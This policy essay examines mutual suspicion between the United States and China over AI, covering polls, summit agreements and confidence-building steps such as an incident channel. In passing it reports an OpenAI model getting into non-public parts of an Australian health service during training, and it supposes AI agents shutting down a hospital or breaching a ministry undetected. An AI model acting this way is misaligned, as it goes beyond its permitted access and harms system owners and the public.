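In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) make a careful case for cooperation and warn against naively trusting what Beijing says about safety. But they also write that the United States and China "obviously" share an interest in the survival of the human race, which many experts think superintelligent AI could threaten. The two countries do share that interest, but it doesn't follow that both governments believe AI threatens human survival, and governments act on their beliefs. Doves who infer the shared belief from the shared interest are mirror-imaging, which is close to what Chan accuses AI safety experts of doing.

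Hawks can make a similar mistake. An American who agrees with Sacks that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage may assume that Xi is also racing for it, because anyone in his position would. Some Chinese laboratories are aiming for superintelligence, but the government's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through the economy. Leaders who thought a single breakthrough would decide everything would probably not start there. An American can find out which view Xi holds only by studying what China says and does.

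The opposite mistake is to assume that Chinese people must think differently. Abbe describes a study in which American adults said they wanted less military activity in the South China Sea but thought that Chinese citizens would prefer to escalate. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that Chinese people shared their preferences, while the rest relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and domineering. In another study, British and American students overestimated how collectivist Chinese students were. American adults gave more accurate answers after researchers prompted them to think about similarities. Assuming that a rival is like oneself is therefore sometimes more accurate than relying on a stereotype.

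Attribution bias is easiest to see in export controls. American officials say they restrict chips because China could use them in weapons. American fighter jets and missiles contain rare-earth magnets, so a Chinese official could give the same reason for restricting magnet exports. An American who calls the chip controls prudent and the magnet controls aggressive needs to name some difference other than which country imposed them. One possible difference is that China relaxed its controls as part of a trade truce, which suggests that it wanted leverage more than protection. But Washington has also allowed some chip sales while bargaining with Beijing, so the same reasoning would have to apply to the chip controls.

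The United States and China have long interpreted even friendly policies differently. Americans usually describe the decades in which they welcomed trade and contact with China as cooperative, but Chinese leaders saw a Trojan horse from the start and feared that the contact would weaken the Party, according to The Strategist's *The ‘regime security dilemma’ in US–China relations*. An American offer to train Chinese AI safety researchers could arouse the same fear.

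Americans may not become less suspicious as their lead in AI grows. *The Damocles Delusion* reports an experiment in which Americans felt more threatened when their country's power was rising than when it was declining. In American diplomatic records from the Cold War, officials who expressed a stronger sense of American power also saw more danger from the Soviet Union and China. If AI has the same effect, a larger lead could make American officials less willing to accept limits on it.

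Both hawks and doves can engage in wishful thinking. Some doves conclude that China must be willing to make an agreement because only an agreement can prevent a disaster. Some hawks reason that since nobody can verify an agreement today, more pressure must eventually produce a China that will accept one. Both conclusions might be right, but anyone who badly wants a conclusion to be true should ask for better evidence than usual.

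### Do the remedies work?

Heuer's remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists several explanations of a rival's behaviour, then checks which of them each piece of evidence contradicts. She prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Xi's speeches about human control of AI would be weak evidence under this method because they fit nearly every explanation of what he wants.

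The method is sensible, but it has done poorly in tests. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned to use it with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The researchers got much better results with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

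A red team is a group that argues the rival's case or attacks the prevailing view. The US Army taught officers to do this at Fort Leavenworth until 2020. Abbe describes one exercise in which officers wrote down how each side saw itself and the other, then compared the four answers. A China specialist might use it to notice that Americans see their chip controls as narrow while Chinese officials see them as a blockade.

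Red teams can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a panel of outside experts who were mostly hawks, reassess Soviet intentions using the agency's secret evidence. The panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, with some reason, since CIA analysts had tended to assume that Soviet generals thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But Team B also made large errors. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that one might exist anyway. A red team on China should therefore include people who disagree with one another, and someone should check its predictions later.

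Pressure to conform may make it hard for people in Washington to judge China's intentions independently. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy professionals and interviewed more than 50. They found a variety of views on China, but many participants complained of "groupthink" or "hawkflation". Davis (2014) points out in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts* that intelligence analysts also have to agree their estimates with colleagues and satisfy their organisation's norms.

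When people state their forecasts as probabilities, we can later check who was wrong. Suppose a hawk gives a 10% chance that Beijing will let foreign inspectors into a large data centre by the end of 2027, and a dove gives 60%. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the inspectors get in, the hawk scores 0.81 and the dove 0.16. If they do not, the hawk scores 0.01 and the dove 0.36. One question proves little, but 50 such questions should make it fairly clear whose picture of China is more useful.

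Forecasting also has better experimental support than most remedies. In a four-year tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, about an hour of training made forecasters between 6% and 11% more accurate. Forecasting's main weakness here is that people can score forecasts about what China does but not about what Xi wants. Even a forecaster with a good record while China is behind in AI could be wrong about how it would behave once it caught up.

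In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Jackson recommends that officials cultivate what Kenneth Booth and Nicholas Wheeler called a security dilemma sensibility. This means asking whether a rival might be acting out of fear, and whether one's own actions might have caused that fear. He considers it the only near-term fix for the mistrust that both countries' security bureaucracies encourage. The question is worth asking, but the surveys by Bell and Quek suggest that a simple reminder will not change many minds.

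Abbe prefers what she calls perspective seeking, which means looking for information about the rival's view rather than imagining it. An American official could read Chinese regulators' documents in the original and ask Chinese scientists what they expect from AI, after writing down which answers would surprise her. Few Americans can read the documents because few know Chinese, and travel between the two countries has fallen since the pandemic.

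## What do the two publics and their elites think of each other?

Most Americans dislike China, and most Chinese people think the United States is trying to hold their country back. Yet majorities in both countries want their governments to cooperate with each other at least some of the time. No national poll in either country seems to include a direct question about whether people would support an agreement with the rival to limit AI, so we have to infer the answer from questions about trade, engagement and the pace of AI development.

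### How Americans see China

American opinion of China was at its worst in 2023 and 2024 and has improved since. *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) traced three measures of that opinion in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of China | 14% | 16% | 21% | 27% |
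| Confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs | 8% | 9% | 13% | 17% |
| Calls China an enemy, not a competitor or partner | 38% | 42% | 33% | 28% |

The 2026 figures in the first two rows come from a March survey of 3,507 adults, and those in the third row come from a January survey of 8,512 adults. In January, 60% called China a competitor and 10% called it a partner. In 2012, only 15% called it an enemy, according to question records from Pew Research Center (2026).

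Other pollsters find the same trend. In February 2026, 34% of Americans had a favourable view of China, up from 15% in 2023, according to Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026). This is still low by historical standards. Gallup recorded the same figure in 1989 after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, down from 72% earlier that year.

More Americans want to cooperate with China than like it, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports from the annual survey of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank. The Council questioned 2,156 adults in July 2026 (Exame, *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa*, 2026). In the survey, 57% supported friendly cooperation and engagement with China, while 40% preferred to limit its growing influence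 (최, *'중국 10년전보다 더 존중받아', 미국인 57% 대중관계개선 필요*, 2026). Support for cooperation had been 68% in 2019. It had risen from 40% to 53% by 2025, according to *Popular support* (Zhang, 2025), an article in a Chinese state magazine that welcomed the change.

Americans' views of China differ sharply by party and age. In Pew's January survey, 44% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats called China an enemy. Among Republicans, the share was 55% for those aged 50 and over and 32% for those under 50.

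The Chicago Council could not tell whether Americans had come to like China more or were reacting against Trump's policies, such as his tariffs. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Pew found that favourable views of China rose eight points among Democrats between 2025 and 2026, but only two among Republicans. However, Republican support for cooperation also rose in the Chicago Council's survey, from 33% to 43%. Some Republicans may have followed Trump as he began meeting Xi regularly, while some Democrats may have warmed to China because Trump had put tariffs on it. If so, a new president could reverse part of the change.

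### How Chinese people see the United States

Three recent polls used different methods:

- **By telephone.** Interviewers called random mobile numbers in China between April and June 2025 and questioned 1,002 adults for the Chicago Council and the Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation. Only 17% called the United States a friend of China, and 83% said it was not, as Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, reported.
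- **Online, by a Chinese university.** Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) collected 2,000 valid responses in July and September 2025. Respondents rated the United States 2.38 out of 5, up from 1.85 in 2024, according to CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025).
- **From an online panel.** The Carter Center and Emory University questioned 2,506 adults between October 2025 and January 2026. They gave the United States 34 points out of 100, and 73% called it a threat to China's national security, according to the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*. In a pilot survey the previous summer, the figures had been 37 points and 61%.

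The rise in the CISS rating and the fall in the Carter Center's are compatible, because CISS finished its survey before China and the United States clashed over rare earths and tariffs in October. Part of the jump from 61% to 73% may also be due to changes in wording, which the Carter Center used the pilot to refine.

Americans feel about as cold towards China. They rated it 37 out of 100 on average in September 2026, up from 28 in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (2026).

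CISS reports that 79% of Chinese respondents thought the core American strategy was to contain China's development and rise, while 13% thought the United States wanted healthy competition and 15% thought it wanted to cooperate. (Some evidently chose more than one answer.) Most of the Chinese public therefore shares the suspicion that Chinese officials express about American AI policy, or at least tells pollsters so.

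CISS also asked how seriously various dangers threatened China. Strategic competition with the United States came first, with 60% rating the threat high or very high, compared with 44% for a technological blockade and 30% for uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI. This fits Kyle Chan's view that people in China worry about AI but fear other things more.

### Disliking a country and wanting a deal with it

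People can dislike a country, distrust its government and still want an agreement with it. CISS found in 2024 that Chinese respondents aimed their negative feelings at the American government, not at ordinary Americans. Still, in the telephone poll, 61% wanted China to mix friendly cooperation with limits on American power, and another 23% wanted mainly cooperation.

Of the respondents, 84% supported at least some cooperation with the United States, and 17% called it a friend. Even if everyone in that 17% supported cooperation, at least 67% of respondents wanted some cooperation with a country they did not consider a friend.

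The same calculation is rougher for Americans because the figures come from different surveys. Pew found that 71% view China unfavourably, and the Chicago Council found that 57% want cooperation. If both figures are right, at least 28% of Americans must hold both views, and the true share is probably higher.

Support for a specific bargain is better evidence than support for cooperation in general. In two surveys with NPR and Ipsos in March and May 2026, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that majorities of Americans favoured a deal in which Washington lowered tariffs and China bought more farm goods (*Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 2026). The Carter Center found that 68% of Chinese respondents thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation.

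However, a trade deal is easier to support than a limit on AI. A buyer of soybeans can see whether they arrive, and an American who dislikes the deal loses little if China cheats. Also, respondents who see a common interest in technology may be thinking of chip sales, which would help China compete, rather than joint restraint.

### What Americans say about racing China in AI

In 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted China, the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Among Americans, 13% trusted China and 76% did not (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). Americans were split on their own government, with 44% trusting it and 47% not. Across the 25 countries, a median of 27% trusted China and 37% trusted the United States. The American figures come from surveys of 3,605 adults in March and 5,023 in June,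 according to IT-Online.

Pew did not poll in China, so there is no matching figure for Chinese trust in Washington. Pew's question also covers more than intentions. An American might answer no because they think that China regulates AI mainly to censor it, or that no government can regulate AI well, and still expect China to keep an agreement that suited it.

Distrust of Beijing extends to Chinese companies. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people, 70% agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its army, so that helping one can help the other. The figure comes from American Compass, a conservative think tank that takes sides on China policy.

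Americans do not seem eager for a race. In September 2026, 64% told the Associated Press-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

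The Chicago Council's surveys this year had similar results. El Baz and Bach (2026) report in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* that half of Americans called AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests, compared with 41% who said so of China's territorial ambitions.

Americans' answers vary when pollsters ask them to weigh caution against staying ahead of other countries. In December 2025, eight in 10 registered voters preferred careful development of AI, and two in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Fox News). But when Politico's pollsters asked in September 2026 whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, Americans were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

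Although some polls that mention falling behind find voters split, a majority in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In an earlier poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked respondents about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

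The argument about China therefore persuades some Americans but not most. All these questions are about the United States slowing down while China may not. Some who rejected a slowdown in Politico's poll would presumably accept one that also bound China, though others would expect China to cheat.

Many Americans also wrongly think China is ahead in AI. In June 2026, 36% of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and 33% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). People in some allied countries make the same mistake, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026). Americans who think China leads might see a mutual freeze as locking the United States into second place, just as many Chinese officials fear a freeze would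 do to China. Telling these Americans that the United States is ahead could make them more willing to accept a freeze, or more anxious to protect the lead.

### What surveys of elites add

CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* reports that none of the 79 former American officials and China experts it surveyed in December 2025 thought that China sees the United States as a close partner. This result is little help in comparing them with the public, because CSIS asked them how China sees America, while Pew asked Americans how they themselves see China.

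Foreign policy professionals described "hawkflation" to Cerny and Truex, which suggests that people in Washington feel pressure to sound tougher on China than they are. Public support for cooperation has risen since 2024, so the gap between what voters want and what officials think they can safely say may have grown. Nobody seems to have measured that gap by asking voters and officials the same questions about AI.

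Surveys of what Chinese officials or AI researchers think of American intentions, if any exist, are not well known outside China. The nearest substitute is a 2024 survey of students at elite Chinese universities, some of whom will work in government and AI laboratories. About 61% believed that AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% thought it would be safe whatever the level of cooperation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*.

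The 61% gives doves only limited evidence that China's future leaders want an agreement. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, as the least likely cause of human extinction, according to *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They may have wanted cooperation against more ordinary dangers. Students are also not officials, and AI has changed a lot since 2024.

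### Can we believe Chinese polls?

People in China have reason to be careful when a stranger asks about politics. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) uses a list experiment to test how careful they are. Researchers show one group several harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Party. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one, but no one has revealed whether they personally do.

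When Carter, Carter and Schick asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%.

Chinese poll respondents take less risk in answering questions about the United States than questions about the Party, but they still take some. Those who like America have more reason to hide it than those who dislike it, so Chinese opinion may be warmer than it appears in polls. But respondents who think Beijing is too soft on Washington may hide that too.

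Chinese respondents' answers also depend on what they have just read. CISS gave some of them a news report about trade with the United States first. Those who read nothing rated the United States 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 after a negative report, 48 after a positive one and 50 after a neutral one. The neutral report may have raised ratings because respondents usually see more critical news. CISS asked its other questions about the United States after these reports, which could have affected the 79% figure for containment. CISS was also careless in places. For example, it puts "complete support" for trade countermeasures at 94.78%, then at 49% and 56% for two of the groups.

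Kafura and colleagues acknowledge the problems of self-censorship, a closed media environment and drawing a representative sample, but point out that repeated surveys by different organisations show similar patterns. The similarity is some reassurance about sampling, but less about self-censorship, because fear would push the answers in every survey the same way.

American poll results can also depend on the survey method. In the spring of 2020, 27% of Americans told Pew's telephone interviewers that they had a favourable view of China, but only 19% said so in Pew's online panel. This eight-point difference is larger than the rise in favourable views between 2025 and 2026, so we should compare polls only with earlier ones that used the same method.

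### Does opinion constrain the leaders?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a tax bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for 10 years. In a poll three months earlier, 58% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, wanted the government to regulate AI strictly (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The researchers claim only that the senators and the public agreed. Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed the provision, and governors generally want to keep their powers regardless of public opinion.

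*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, provides better evidence that public opinion can influence policy. They described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and varied what they said about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when they believed the public favoured it.

Public opinion has not yet constrained Trump much on AI. He opposes a slowdown although most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and 67% disapprove of how he handles the issue. He may feel safe ignoring public opinion because he cannot run again and few people base their votes on AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that polls before the November midterms showed a wary public that did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided its votes. The AI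 industry's political groups did take notice, and spent little on contested general-election races after spending $50.7 million on the primaries. But much of the public anger was about data centres and electricity bills, not China.

This leaves a president fairly free to race or to negotiate. A treaty would be harder because it would need 67 votes in the Senate, so some Republicans would have to support it. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 63% want to limit China's influence and 36% want cooperation. They might accept a treaty from Trump that they would reject from a Democrat.

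The Carter Center's pollsters say that Chinese public opinion shapes how Beijing defines threats and adjusts its foreign policy (*Center Experts Share What China Actually Thinks*). But their telephone poll gives some evidence that Beijing's foreign policy shapes public opinion. After Washington and Beijing announced their tariff truce on 12 May 2025, the share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13% to 20%, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. Either the truce changed people's minds, or it changed what they thought they could safely say. In both cases, Xi would probably not have to wait for public approval before signing an AI agreement.

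He still has some reason to care about it, as the protests that preceded the end of strict Covid controls showed. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe used survey experiments in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) to study how Chinese citizens react when their government backs down in a territorial dispute. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but approved more of restraint if the government justified it by promising future success.

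Xi could defend limits on AI to his own public in the same way, by saying that patience now would help China lead later. American hawks would read that argument as proof that he meant to break the agreement.

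## Can mutual suspicion be reduced, and by what steps?

Since 2024 American and Chinese leaders have made a handful of agreements about AI, but nearly all of them required the two sides to give up so little that a government planning to exploit the other would have made them too. Some are still worth having, because a telephone line can prevent an accident even between governments that deeply distrust each other. But to lower suspicion, a government has to do something that an expansionist state would refuse and a security-seeking state could accept.

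### What the leaders have agreed

| Meeting | What they agreed | Who has confirmed it | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | How far AI may advise those people |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To begin an official dialogue on AI | Both governments | Its subjects and members |
| Washington, September 2026 | To hold another session by November and set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
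| Shenzhen, November 2026 | To set up "guardrails" and keep people involved in major military operations | American officials | Almost everything |

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States made no new concession, since it had adopted that policy in 2022. The statement would still allow an AI system to warn a president of incoming missiles, recommend a response and leave him six minutes to approve it, because a person would make the final decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use in those systems, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

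In its announcement after the Beijing meeting, China did not say what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists. Before the meeting, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off", which seemed to call for something broader.

The governments published more in September. The White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry used almost the same words but kept the term AI (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

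As written, these texts commit each government to exchange views and set up a line, but not to report any particular incident, answer within a certain time, or change how its companies build AI. Bessent expects more, including prompt warnings and an exchange of methods for testing models before release. China's public summary listed none of these subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

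By China's count, the dialogue has met once. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry said on 28 September that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would run the dialogue as part of their trade talks and had already held the first session. That session was probably a conversation among trade negotiators. Xinhua's account of the 20 September talks in New York, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* did not count that session and called the November talks "inaugural". Neither government seems to have announced that a separate November session took place.

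Running the dialogue through the trade talks also exposes it to trade disputes. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over it could easily stop the AI talks as well. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

### The "minimum guardrails"

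On the day of the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two months later he told reporters, without giving details, that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC after meeting Xi. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented the guardrails as an agreement, but also reported Trump's admission that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. In Xinhua's account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication to guard against AI's risks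 and did not mention guardrails. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared just after the summit. The "minimum guardrails" are therefore Trump's description of a conversation, and nobody could yet say what would violate them.

The military promise is nearly as vague. Bessent said on television that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles within seconds would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the promise would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military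 AI*.

### Judging the possible steps

The table applies two tests to steps that either government might take next. The answers are judgments, and some would change with the details.

| Step | Would an expansionist state take it too? | Could a security-seeking state afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| Join an incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| Report an incident that the rival had missed | Seldom | Usually, if the report leaves out technical secrets |
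| Share methods for testing models | Probably, to learn from the other side | Yes, except for tests that teach people how to do harm |
| Publish safety tests | Yes, if the results are good | Yes |
| Delay a leading model that fails a test | Seldom | For a few months |
| Promise not to use AI in certain ways | Yes, if nobody can check | Usually |
| Attend track-two talks | Yes | Yes |
| Pause new chip controls for a few weeks | Yes | Yes |
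| Sell the rival its best chips | Seldom | Only if the rival is not expansionist |

Most of the steps that would do a government little harm are also easy to fake. Reporting a hidden incident or delaying a model would be harder to fake, because either step would embarrass the government that took it and help its rival.

Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company shuts down a hospital in Ohio, and a Chinese official calls Washington to say it was an accident. A government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would say the same thing. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. The official would be more believable if he also handed over the agent's logs and a way to stop it, because an attacker would want the agent to keep running. The two governments could require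 both in the rules for the channel they use for such calls.

The United States and China would have to take several steps before they could open a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that each country needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report such incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution favors quickly alerting the two leaders to anything that affects nuclear command systems.

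A crisis channel helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The United States now has more chances to send a convincing signal through the channel, because most of the known incidents involve American models. During a training exercise in June, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese ministry's systems undetected and Washington reported it anyway, Chinese officials would have some reason to believe Washington's next report.

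Shared testing need not expose secrets. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. American and Chinese scientists could run the same tests on one of these models and compare their results. Outsiders can also repeat the tests that its developer publishes, so they are likely to discover any false results. Published tests of an open model are therefore better evidence than those of a closed American one, which outsiders mostly cannot check.

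Each side learns little from track-two talks about what the other government wants, but the participants can do work that officials have not done, such as defining an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in The Straits Times whether the term would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. Scholars from both countries could draft an answer without committing anyone to it.

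Chip sales are a poor first step. The United States gives up little by selling China older chips, and Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, so Beijing would learn little about American intentions from permission to buy more. Selling the best chips would be a much stronger signal, but the United States could not take them back if it had misjudged China. A short pause in new controls is easier to reverse. It would remove one reason for Beijing to think Washington hostile, though it would not prove that Washington was friendly.

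### Graduated concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood suggested that one state could begin with small concessions and enlarge them if the rival responded. He called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. Slightly simplified, his advice to a state was:

1. Announce each step beforehand and say that it is meant to reduce tension.
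2. Carry it out on schedule, in a way that the rival can check.
3. Invite the rival to respond, but do not make the step conditional on a response.
4. Keep taking small steps for a while even if the rival does nothing.
5. Never give up the ability to defend yourself, and resist any attempt to take advantage.
6. Take larger steps as the rival responds.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of 1963 as a test of this approach in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). In June, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts, and the test ban followed in August.

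Kennedy had given up little, because the United States had finished a large series of tests the year before. Gorbachev's pause in testing in 1985 was similar, yet Reagan's officials dismissed it. Khrushchev may have wanted an agreement more than they did. If so, GRIT mainly helps governments that already want an agreement see that their rival wants one too. Osgood hoped for more, but such governments do sometimes misjudge each other, as the security-seeking players at Purdue did.

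The first President Bush took a much larger step in September 1991, when he announced that the United States would withdraw almost all its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and both men were worried about who would end up with its weapons.

Washington might begin by telling Beijing about every known case in which an American AI agent has entered a Chinese system. It could then invite Chinese scientists to watch a safety test, and later delay the release of a model that failed one. Beijing might respond by requiring all its leading developers to publish their test results.

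Kydd's model suggests that an expansionist state will readily match small concessions to appear trustworthy. Osgood would answer that the concessions grow. An expansionist state has to give up more each time until the deception is no longer worth it, and its rival can learn about its intentions from the point at which it stops. But this takes time, and if each exchange of concessions took four months, AI models would double in capability during each one, by McGuire's estimate.

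### Why strict reciprocity teaches little

Many diplomats prefer to trade concessions one for one. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod showed how well this can work. He invited experts to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A selfish player usually does best against it by cooperating.

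But if selfish players cooperate too, we can learn little from their cooperation about what they want. We can show this with the payoffs from Kydd's model, in which an expansionist state gets 1 from each round of mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting a cooperative rival. Suppose one breach ends the cooperation for good, and let *p* be the probability that another round follows each one.

- If the expansionist state always cooperates, it expects 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*).
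- If it exploits its rival at once, it gets 2 and then nothing.

A state that is not security-seeking cooperates if *p* is more than one half, and a security-seeking state would cooperate as well. Because both types would cooperate in that case, an American official who began with a 0.3 probability that China was security-seeking should still put it at 0.3 after 10 years of perfect Chinese compliance.

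The cooperation could also break down if a breach became more valuable. If a breach were worth 10 instead of 2, because it brought a decisive lead in AI, the expansionist state would cooperate only if *p* were above 0.9. It could therefore keep every promise while it had little to gain from a breach, and still break one when the gain was large enough.

Strict reciprocity is still a good policy for a government that only wants restraint and can see when the rival stops exercising it. A government that wants to know whether the rival would hold back even when it could gain more by cheating has to look at what the rival does when it gets nothing in return. Osgood's advice not to make each step conditional is useful because a concession made without a reward reveals more about the rival than one made in an exchange.

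### Rules at home

How a government treats its own AI companies is one of the few things it decides without expecting a reward from its rival. Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that states reveal their motives partly through domestic policy, such as how they treat minorities who cannot retaliate. A government that slowed its own AI laboratories to make their models safer might reveal its motives in a similar way, since it would be risking some of the country's lead.

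Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side has asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. An American law requiring companies to report serious incidents would partly answer that question. It would also supply the information the incident channel needs, and it would be harder for the next president to abandon than a promise to Xi.

Domestic rules are better evidence of what a government fears than of how it would treat its rival. If the United States regulated its AI laboratories strictly, it would show that it took runaway AI seriously, but it might still want to hold China back, as many Chinese readers thought Amodei did. Strict Chinese rules on AI agents would likewise be good evidence that China was concerned about the risks, but weaker evidence that it was not expansionist.

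### Objections to talking

China might use the talks to buy time for its laboratories to catch up, but this would work only if the United States held something back because of the talks. It has not done so yet, since the Commerce Department restricted rentals of computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. This concern is a much stronger argument against a long pause in chip controls than against talks alone. McGuire, who expects China to negotiate in bad faith, nevertheless told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, VOA reported.

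Chinese analysts have a similar worry. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has said much the same, so Cui is probably right. But China would not necessarily lose by taking part, because an incident channel protects the country that is behind as well as the one ahead.

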